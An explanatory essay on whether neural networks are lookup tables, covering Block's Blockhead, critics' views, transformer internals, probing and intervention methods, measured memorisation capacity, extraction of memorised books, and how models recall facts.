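# Are neural networks lookup tables? Memorisation, interpolation and learned algorithms

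## What does it mean to call a neural network a lookup table?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. What it does depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a body of examples. Large language models such as GPT and Claude are neural networks of one type, the transformer, and are trained mostly on text. They take a passage and predict what comes next. People have disagreed about how they do this ever since they began to do it well. Some critics hold that very little goes on inside and that the network is, in the usual shorthand, a lookup table. On this view, the weights amount to a store of the training text, and the network answers a question with whatever is stored for the nearest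 match.

A literal lookup table is a stored list of inputs with their outputs. Answering means finding the right entry, and no work is shared between entries. One example is the multiplication table on a classroom wall, which has 144 entries, from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that this table is no help with 13 × 12. A child who knows long multiplication can work out 13 × 12 and, given enough time, any other product, because the same few steps work for all of them. Long multiplication is an algorithm, meaning a computation built from reused steps with intermediate results, which covers many more inputs than it has parts.

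In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of a lookup table, a machine that converses entirely by looking up stored replies. A judge types to an unseen partner for an hour and tries to tell whether it is a person. The number of possible conversations is huge but finite, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. Programmers list every conversation in which the partner's remarks make sense, and the machine stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds those that begin A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It can continue for the whole hour without making a remark that is out of place. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster",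 since all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them.

Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. Block meant it to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not on the behaviour alone. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) replied that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat Blockhead as the null hypothesis for language models, which evidence has to refute before anyone accepts a more interesting explanation.

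In its complete form it is easy to refute. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and consider only prompts of 20 tokens, about one sentence. The number of different prompts is

50,000^20 = (5 × 10^4)^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 10^94.

PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text, according to Millière and Buckner. Even if every 20-token string in that text were different, training would have covered fewer than one in 10^81 of the possible 20-token prompts.

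Nearly all of those 10^94 strings are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. Block took an old estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's talk, which gives 10^1500 conversations. Leaving out the nonsense therefore helps with a single sentence, though 10^15 entries would still be about 3,000 for every parameter in PaLM 2, but it hardly helps with a conversation. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) describes the trade-off: a table answers in a single step, but its size grows exponentially with sentence length. Block granted that tricks for saving memory only postpone this explosion, but he needed his machine only to be logically possible.

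The calculation rules out a full table of prompts, but not a partial table with entries for things that occurred in training and some rule for finding the closest entry. The critics worth answering all have something like that in mind.

The dispute is about how neural networks compute their outputs, so inputs and outputs alone can't settle it either. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length from a finite vocabulary, so it computes a function on finitely many inputs, and as Yetman notes, one could in principle write out any such function as a table. The same is true of a pocket calculator. The addition table for an eight-digit calculator would have about 10^16 entries, but we know that the calculator's circuits add column by column and carry instead of looking up the answer.

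### Four versions of the claim

People who say that networks "just memorise" mean at least four different things, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

The most literal meaning is that the weights store pieces of the training text and the outputs consist of those pieces, whole or spliced. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues came close to this in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", which described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman observes that the phrase can be read in two ways. It may describe only the task of continuing text in line with the statistics of other text, which is accurate but leaves the mechanism open. Or it may mean that the model draws at random from a stored table of sequences, which is a claim about mechanism and could be false. In 2020, Bender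 and Alexander Koller had argued that to respond sensibly to new inputs, such a model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". That follows only if the model has no method other than memorising pairs, which is the point in dispute.

A second group of critics says that networks interpolate, meaning that they predict a new case from its similarity to stored training cases. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the most ambitious version of this claim in 2020, with a theorem that any network trained by the standard method is approximately a machine that stores its training examples and weighs them by similarity. A toy example from Yetman shows how such a system can handle words it hasn't stored. An English–French translator stores *kitten* → *chaton* and indexes it by the letter pairs in *kitten* (ki, it, tt, te, en). The unknown word *kitty* shares three pairs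 with *kitten* and fewer with any other stored word, so the system correctly answers *chaton*. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and persistent critic of claims that language models reason, calls this kind of process approximate retrieval.

Yetman replies that the buckets of letter pairs are representations, meaning internal states that stand for some property of the input and that later steps use. So approximate retrieval is not an alternative to representation. This is a fair reply, but whether a network represents its input is a separate question from whether it works out its answer. A network could represent letter pairs perfectly and still only return the answer stored for the nearest word.

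The writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT as a "blurry JPEG" of the web, a compressed copy whose gaps the model fills with plausible guesses. This description falls between storage and interpolation. The metaphor is limited because compression, taken far enough, no longer resembles storage. For example, the most compact way to keep a very long list of correct sums is to keep the procedure for adding.

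François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library for neural networks, holds a subtler view, that the stored items are small programs rather than texts. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), he called a language model "a continuous, interpolative kind of database" containing millions of these programs, such as one that makes a noun plural or one that rewrites a passage in the style of Shakespeare. The prompt acts as a search query. A few months later he put it more bluntly, in a remark that Willison (2024) reproduced: the models "work via memorization and interpolation". In an interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he applied this view to a school problem. A class has 30 students; a fifth are twelve years old, a third are thirteen and a tenth are eleven; how many are none of these? Models of the time got nearly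 all such problems right. This did not impress Chollet, who said that the model has a template for problems of this shape, puts in the new numbers and runs it, which he called "program fetching". He wanted to see a system that could put together a new program on the spot for a task unlike any it had encountered, and he had built a set of puzzles, ARC, to test for that.

This is a large concession, because a template that takes any numbers and runs a calculation on them is a small algorithm in the sense given above, and no table of answers could replace it. Chollet's complaint was about flexibility, meaning where the programs come from and what happens when none of them fits. He also objected to models that answer with fixed weights and no further search. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he later described 2024 as a pivotal year in which research turned towards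 systems that adapt while they work on a problem.

In the last version of the claim, networks apply many heuristics, meaning narrow rules that are each right for one class of inputs. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems, is among those who describe language models this way. Joseph Weizenbaum's mock psychiatrist, a program from the 1960s, used rules like these. It scanned what the user typed for ranked keywords. "Father" outranked "everybody", so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Trained networks can learn rules that are hardly better. As Yetman recounts, Tom McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, a language model from Google, tended to judge that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. By that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked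 the judge".

A collection of heuristics is neither a lookup table nor quite an algorithm. It differs from a lookup table because each rule covers many inputs and need not come from a particular training example. It differs from an algorithm because the rules do not build on one another's results, and each fails outside its own class of inputs. Block anticipated something similar when he suggested that one might imitate an ordinary, distractible human with a hybrid of a fairly small store of conversations and a bag of Weizenbaum's tricks.

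### A mixture of mechanisms

The view most directly opposed to all four, at least when they are offered as complete explanations, is that a single model does several of these things at once and also computes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) arranges the mechanisms in a hierarchy. The lowest level is Blockhead-style recall of training text. Counts of which words tend to follow which, and shallow heuristics, are a little higher. The next level consists of internal features that respond to one thing under many descriptions, so that "the colored bridge in SF" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge produce the same activity. These are followed by learned connections between features, which amount to facts, and internal records of a situation that the model updates as the text goes on. The highest level consists of compact circuits,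 which are sets of parts and connections that carry out one identifiable computation for a whole class of inputs.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the higher mechanisms run alongside the lower ones, rather than replacing them, in a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary widely in sophistication and rarely coordinate. They cite research on syllogisms, which found both a circuit that processes logical form correctly and mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible. When a valid argument has absurd premises (all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions), the plausibility mechanisms can outweigh the logical circuit, making the model more likely to reject an inference that the circuit processed correctly.

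An experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues also gives some evidence for the mixture. They looked for weights that matter a great deal to a few inputs and very little to the rest, and removed them. Word-for-word recitation and answers to factual questions got worse, while logical reasoning mostly survived. This is roughly what one would expect if recall and more general processing relied on partly separate weights, and it is hard to reconcile with the network being a lookup table throughout.

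The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys behaviour and mechanisms and reaches a similar conclusion, that language models are more than approximate lookup tables, with some qualifications. The weakness of the mixture view is that it fits almost any finding, since recitation can be assigned to the bottom of the hierarchy and generalisation to the top. The view is specific only when someone can show which mechanism a model uses for which task, and that requires examining the model's internals.

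### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, sometimes in odd places. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 kept 940 as one token but split 941 into 9 and 41, and Millière and Buckner think this inconsistency largely explains why such models struggled with long sums.

The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that at first depends only on the token and its position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and later layers can use what earlier layers added to it.

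The layers alternate between two kinds. One kind, attention, moves information between positions. Each attention layer has many heads. For the current token, each head computes a query, a vector that encodes what kind of information would be useful there. For every position up to the current one, it computes a key, which encodes what kind of information that position holds, and a value, which encodes the information itself. The head compares the query with each key, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's vector. This is how the vector for "bank" comes to represent the side of a river when "mud" and "fish" occur earlier in the sentence.

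A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It first maps the vector to a larger set of neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on little or nothing unless the total exceeds a threshold. The layer then maps the result back to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised example in which one neuron responds when the vector contains both "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and its outgoing weights then add "in San Francisco".

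After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Each run from input to next-token prediction is called a forward pass. When a model writes out its working before it answers (a chain of thought), many forward passes contribute to the answer.

A network's design doesn't determine whether it acts as a lookup table or runs an algorithm. The Golden Gate neuron looks a lot like a table entry, with a pattern going in and a fact coming out. But each layer can use the output of the one before it, so the same parts could equally carry intermediate results from step to step, as an algorithm requires. Which of these the network does depends on its training, and may differ between tasks.

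### Three tests

The easiest thing to check is whether a table would fit in the network's weights. A table of sums for every pair of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, which a network with billions of parameters could easily store, so a perfect score on those sums doesn't rule out a lookup table. There are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, which is too many to store, so a network that reliably added random pairs of them correctly could not be looking up the answers in a table. This test doesn't rule out interpolation or heuristics, however, because a similarity rule or a narrow rule of thumb can cover any number of inputs.

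A system that answers by similarity can be detected with inputs on which similarity misleads. Given the word *kitchen*, the toy translator answers *chaton* as confidently as it does for *kitty*, because both words share three letter pairs with *kitten*. McCoy and colleagues showed in the same way that BERT relied on the shared-words rule, using sentence pairs on which that rule gives the wrong answer. Another approach is to make the memorised answers wrong. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names and then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole scheme, so that each code had a new name but the colours kept their distances and directions from one another. Stored pairs are useless there, yet the model scored 36%, against 13% when the names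 were shuffled at random. As Yetman argues, a stored list of colour names cannot easily explain this result, though a success rate of about a third is little evidence of a clean algorithm.

Behaviour is limited evidence of how a system works, even when the inputs are well chosen. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she gets home with them, she may have used a map, tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in that neighbourhood. If she fails, she may have had a good map but been stopped by roadworks. With language models, it is also hard to know whether an input is unfamiliar, because the training text runs to trillions of tokens.

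The remaining test is to change a step inside the network and see whether the answer changes as it would if the network were following an algorithm. Suppose a network adds 27 and 35 column by column. Its activity should then include a carried 1. Removing it should lower the answer from 62 to 52, and should also lower by ten every other sum of two-digit numbers in which the units carry. A lookup table has no carry to remove. Damaging one of its entries might change its answer to 27 + 35, but would not lower all the other sums by ten.

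Before changing a step, one has to find it, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect some property from the network's internal activity. Yetman's example is a probe trained on one layer of a translation model. The layer's activity is recorded for many English and French sentences, and the probe learns to identify the input language from that activity alone. A linear probe does this with one weighted sum. If **x** is the vector of activity, the probe learns weights **w** and a constant b, and classifies the property as present when **w** · **x** + b is positive.

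A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A large probe might even compute the information itself, which is why researchers prefer small ones, but a small probe may fail to detect information that is present in a more complex form. A probe may also detect the wrong property. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true from the activity of LLaMA, a model from Meta. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time on the kinds of statements they had been trained on. When the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so the probes had probably detected something other than truth.

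Interventions test whether a network uses a pattern found in its internal activity. Researchers change that activity during a run, by deleting part of it or by adding a vector that pushes it in a chosen direction, and watch the output. A team at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz report that the model, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected the output in a way related to the bridge. But ten times the normal maximum is well outside ordinary use, so such a result is better evidence of what a pattern can do than of what it usually does.

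An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because networks often have backups. A step may matter even though another part takes over when that step is removed. Yetman compares this to a house struck by lightning during a kitchen fire, which would have burned down either way. A single pattern of activity can also carry several kinds of information, so a change aimed at one may disturb the others. This makes exact predictions important, because many accidental disturbances could turn 62 into a wrong answer, but few would turn it into 52 and also reduce the other sums that involve carrying by exactly ten.

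## How much of their training data do language models store?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on 50,000 small photographs, each labelled at random with one of ten classes, so that a frog was as likely to be labelled "truck" as "frog". The networks learned all or nearly all of the labels, even though there was no pattern to find, but they did no better than guessing on new pictures. When trained on the true labels, the best of the same networks got more than 85% of new pictures right.

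Storing the random labels takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). One of the networks had about 1.6 million parameters, so it needed to store only about a tenth of a bit per parameter. The experiment showed that ordinary networks can memorise a whole training set, but not whether they do so when there is a pattern to learn. A perfect score on the training pictures doesn't answer that question, because a network that memorised every frog picture and a network that learned what frogs look like would both get one.

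### Capacity in bits

The same ambiguity affects language models. If a model correctly gives the 31 digits of 2^100, it may have stored them or it may have multiplied. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separated the two by way of compression. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, since a passage to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to write down. They compared the model under test with a reference model that stands for the general patterns of the data, and counted as memorised only the bits that the tested model saves beyond the reference:

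memorised bits = log₂ ( max(p_model, p_reference) / p_reference ).

Suppose the reference gives a passage a probability of 2^−150 and the model gives it 2^−30. The model then stores 120 bits about that passage. If the model gives the passage no higher a probability than the reference does, the count is zero, even if the model can easily produce the passage. For real text, the reference is only a stand-in, a model trained on much more data. It may have memorised some of the same passages, which would make the count too low.

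Random strings avoid that problem, because each string's exact probability is known and there are no patterns to generalise from. Morris and colleagues drew strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. They trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these strings. The total stored rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across model sizes, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

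Other ways of counting give lower estimates. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, showing some strings far more often than others. They counted a string as stored once the model predicted at least 90% of its bits. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Part of the gap is probably because strings below this threshold were not counted and because training ended while the models were still slowly improving.

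DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 5.8 trillion bits (0.72 terabytes), or about 0.17 bits per training token.

The text is much bigger, at 132 terabytes if each token takes about four bytes, which is typical for English. A fair comparison should use compressed text, since a model that has learned English doesn't need to store what it can predict from that knowledge. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that even an ideal predictor would need about 2.4 bits per token to encode their training text. The figure depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

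| | Terabytes |
|---|---|
| Training text, raw | 132 |
| Training text, ideally compressed | 10 |
| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 3.2 |
| Storage at 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.72 |
| Storage at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The model could therefore hold about half a percent of the raw text, or 7% of the compressed text, if it stored nothing else. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is extrapolated from models that are tens of thousands of times smaller and differ in design, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token. But even if every bit of every weight were used for storage, two thirds of the compressed text would not fit, so a language model cannot be a table of its training text.

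It can still store a lot of important text. English Wikipedia has roughly five billion words, which at 2.4 bits per token compress to about two gigabytes, so the model would have room for a few hundred copies. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is about 100,000 tokens long, or 30 kilobytes compressed. By the same arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B, a much smaller model from Meta, could hold a million books of that length. This calculation puts a limit on the share of the text that a model can recite, but is very little help in predicting whether it can recite any particular page.

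In the experiment with 100-bit strings, Nguyen and colleagues also replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training. The models learned the new set much faster than they had learned the old one, even though random strings have no shared structure to learn. A lookup table would not show this effect, because storing one entry does not make it easier to store another. The largest one-layer model stored some strings after a single exposure. Attention had apparently learned a reusable way of telling strings apart, which helped the MLP layers to store new ones, so even pure memorisation in a transformer involves some general mechanisms.

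### Reciting books

The usual test for stored text is to give a model 50 tokens from its training data and check whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%.

Some continuations are easy to guess, however, so a fair test has to allow for guessing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 from entries dated afterwards. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the later ones, which gives an estimate of how often it succeeds by guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04%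 was a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. An exact match is therefore good evidence of storage only when it is long.

Averages like these combine texts that models memorise to very different degrees. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books, moving through each book ten characters at a time. They computed the probability that a model would produce the exact next 50 tokens, rather than checking one continuation, and counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in a thousand. This standard is demanding, because a model that gave every token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. In one novel published after the models' training, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability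 of one in 10^15.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in the book collection it was trained on, and less than 2% of most of the books tested. But it had memorised almost all of Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the first few words of chapter one, it could reproduce the whole Harry Potter book almost perfectly. It had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author was suing Meta.

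Commercial chatbots can store nearly whole books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, but it refused to continue after the first chapter, so the low figure reflects its safeguards as much as what it memorised. Most attempts on other books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

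A model can also store text that is too improbable to extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on. After they removed quotations from the later novel, the model gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any passage of the later one. But those probabilities went down to around 10^−21, and only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Exact matching also misses text that a model can reproduce with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage that the model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five tokens changed.

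For a few famous books, the most literal version of the lookup claim is right. The model has stored the text, and the preceding words serve as the key for looking up the next ones.

Repetition is the main reason why models store some texts and not others. Popular books are quoted, excerpted and pirated all over the web, so their sentences appear many times in the training data. Research summarised in *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that models also piece together memorised text from passages that only partly overlap. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces recitation. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a set of web text, and once the set was large enough, their models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones. They concluded that extraction is weak evidence of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that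 this goes too far, since a match can still be evidence when its probability is far above that of comparable unseen text. The disagreement looks smaller than it sounds, because if repetition is the main cause, we would expect recitation to disappear from data without repeats and to persist for widely copied books such as Harry Potter.

Model size also affects memorisation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that a three-billion-parameter model memorised more than a one-billion-parameter model trained under the same conditions, and that recall was best near the beginning of a repeated excerpt. Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorise a passage. But size alone doesn't explain the Harry Potter results. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but the passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing cover a quarter of the book, compared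 with 91% of the book for the newer model. Meta trained the newer model on about ten times as much text, which probably included many more copies of the book.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Vitaly Feldman, 2020) argues that a network may need to memorise some of its training examples to learn its subject well. Real data have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. A collection of bird photographs may contain thousands of sparrows and a single picture of a rare warbler. The learner can't tell whether that picture shows a real species or has the wrong label, but memorising it is the safer choice. If the species is real, more pictures of it will turn up later, and a learner that ignored the first will get them wrong. If the label is wrong, memorising it does little harm, because similar pictures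 are unlikely to appear again.

In Feldman's model of the problem this becomes a bound,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off training cases the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the expected share of future cases that belong to a group seen once in training. With n training cases and a long tail, τ is on the order of 1/n. If a fifth of a million training cases are one-offs, a learner that refuses to memorise any of them could lose accuracy on something like a fifth of new cases, give or take a constant factor. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang then tested the idea on image classifiers. Training without the memorised pictures reduced accuracy on new pictures by more than training without the same number of random ones.

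The argument concerns classification, where an answer is a single label, but something similar seems to hold for generating text. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models on artificial languages with known grammars. They counted a string as memorised only once the model predicted it better than it ever could when trained on all the other strings. By the time a model reached its best performance on new strings, it had already memorised some of its training strings. Models memorised rare strings first by this measure, although frequent strings come first when the test is simply whether a model can recite them. The difference arises because frequent strings tend to use common grammatical rules, which the model can learn from other strings.

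These experiments are also the best reply to anyone who takes Feldman's result as support for the lookup view, because the models learned the grammar and memorised the exceptions. Feldman's bound implies that a good learner must fit its one-off cases, but not that it handles common cases in the same way. The tail also contains skills as well as isolated facts. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In small models, updates for common tasks kept overwriting what little the model had learned about the rare ones. Larger models had room to keep it until the next example, so their extra capacity went partly into rare skills.

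There is some evidence on the other side. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained tiny transformers on all single-digit additions and subtractions except the four that combine 5 and 7. The smallest, with about 1,500 parameters, got the missing four right every time but could learn only 8% of a list of fifty capital cities. Every larger model learned all the capitals and all the sums it was shown but failed on all four missing sums, as a lookup table would. No model of any size solved the missing sums when trained on sums and capitals together.

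I would be a mistake to lean on this result heavily, though.

With only 196 training examples, a table is an easy solution and there is little pressure to find another. The smallest model had not learned to add either, since it got none of the new sums with numbers up to 19 right.

### Predicting a transformer from word counts

A more direct test of the table view is to build a lookup table from the training text and compare it with the model. Counting n-grams, or runs of n tokens, gives a table of what followed each short phrase and how often. The table's prediction is the most frequent continuation.

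*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Timothy Nguyen, 2024) compared small transformers, trained on simple children's stories or on Wikipedia, with rules that predict the next token from tables of counts. The rules used at most the last few tokens of the context. Some skipped a token or allowed any token in its place, so the prediction after "the tired dog" could use the counts for "the dog". For each context, Nguyen took the rule whose prediction was closest to the transformer's. That rule's top choice matched the transformer's 79% of the time on the stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

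These high numbers support the critics, since much of what a small language model does with ordinary text looks like the use of short-range statistics. But they overstate how well a lookup table would do, because the procedure picks the rule by checking it against the transformer's answer. A working table would need a way to select which words of the context matter, and the counts don't provide one. Nguyen presented the rules as descriptions of the predictions, not as an explanation of them. The match was worse where transformers trained separately on the same data tended to disagree, and worse on Wikipedia than on the stories, whose language is much simpler. A rule that covers only a few tokens also can't take account of a name or a fact from earlier in the passage, except by luck.

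The table can also use context of any length. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues' *Infini-gram* (2024) finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in a huge body of text and predicts whatever came next there. It predicted the next token of human-written text correctly 47% of the time, against 29% for a table of five-token runs, and was much more accurate when it found a long match. The index takes seven bytes per token, more than the text itself. For 33 trillion tokens, that would be about 230 terabytes, some 300 times the estimated storage capacity of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

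### Tracing answers to their sources

The same kind of index can be used to look for the sources of a model's output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a response from one of the institute's OLMo models and within seconds highlights text that appears word for word in the model's training data. This helps catch recitation, but a match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, and the search can miss documents that influenced the response but share no phrases with it.

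Influence functions address the second problem by estimating how much the probability of a given answer would change if a particular training document had counted for slightly more. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential documents for small models tended to share words with the prompt. In the largest models, influence was spread over many documents, and the most influential were more often related to the prompt in theme. This abstraction was limited, though, because a document's influence almost vanished if it mentioned the same two things as the prompt and answer but in the opposite order.

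In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare recall with reasoning. They ranked five million training documents by their influence on two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. These documents were a small sample of the training data, and influence functions are approximations, so individual rankings should be read with some caution. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer, but tended to show how to solve that type of problem, in formulas or code. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers.

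## How do language models recall facts?

A model can't work out which sport Tim Duncan played from his name or from the sports other athletes played. To answer such questions reliably, it must have stored the facts. Apart from recitation, factual recall is therefore the task for which language models seem most likely to use lookup tables.

### Keys and values in MLP layers

About two thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer are in its MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work as a memory. They called a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value. The better the current vector matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the layer's output. If **x** is the vector entering the layer, and neuron i has key **k**_i and value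 **v**_i, then

output = f(**x** · **k**_1) **v**_1 + f(**x** · **k**_2) **v**_2 + …

where f turns negative numbers into zero. (Many layers also add constants, which I leave out.)

Suppose a model has read "They stayed for a", and that its vector has only three numbers. They record whether the text concerns a length of time, whether the last word is "a", and whether the text concerns food, so **x** = (1, 1, 0). The layer has three neurons:

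| Key | Match with **x** | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | "day" +3, "while" +2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | "lot" +3, "while" +2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | "sandwich" +5 |

In the layer's output, "while" scores highest with 4, and "day" and "lot" score 3 each. Neither active neuron alone would have given "while" the highest score.

Geva and colleagues found that the MLP layers of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia rarely worked like a literal lookup table, in which only one key matches. Each MLP layer had 4,096 neurons, and a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of them. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. When a neuron did agree with the layer, the predicted word was often a very common one, such as "the", or the passage was shorter than five tokens.

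The keys responded to recognisable patterns. The researchers picked 160 neurons and showed graduate students the 25 training passages that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and in upper layers they more often concerned topics, such as television shows. The values were less like the entries of a lookup table. In the upper layers, a value's highest-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's most activating training passage up to 3.5% of the time. That rate is thousands of times higher than chance but far lower than a lookup table's would be.

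Researchers still use the key-value description, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). But the formula holds for every MLP layer, including one that carries a digit in a sum, so the formula alone doesn't show that a layer is a lookup table.

### Recalling an athlete's sport

In a 2023 project called Fact Finding, a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out exactly how a model looks up a fact. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

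The model receives "Michael" and "Jordan" as separate tokens. In its first two layers, attention copies the first name to the position of the surname, where the vector becomes roughly the sum of the two names. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then turn this sum into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. Later, attention carries the sport from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. A simplified version that used only those five MLP layers to process the summed names still gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes tested.

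The MLP layers do the actual lookup. They have to connect Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball without concluding that anyone called Michael Duncan plays it too, so they need the equivalent of a logical AND. One neuron can compute this:

activity = f(Michael + Jordan − 1),

where each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The activity is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. With one such neuron per athlete, the layer would be a lookup table in the plainest sense, but it would need a great many neurons.

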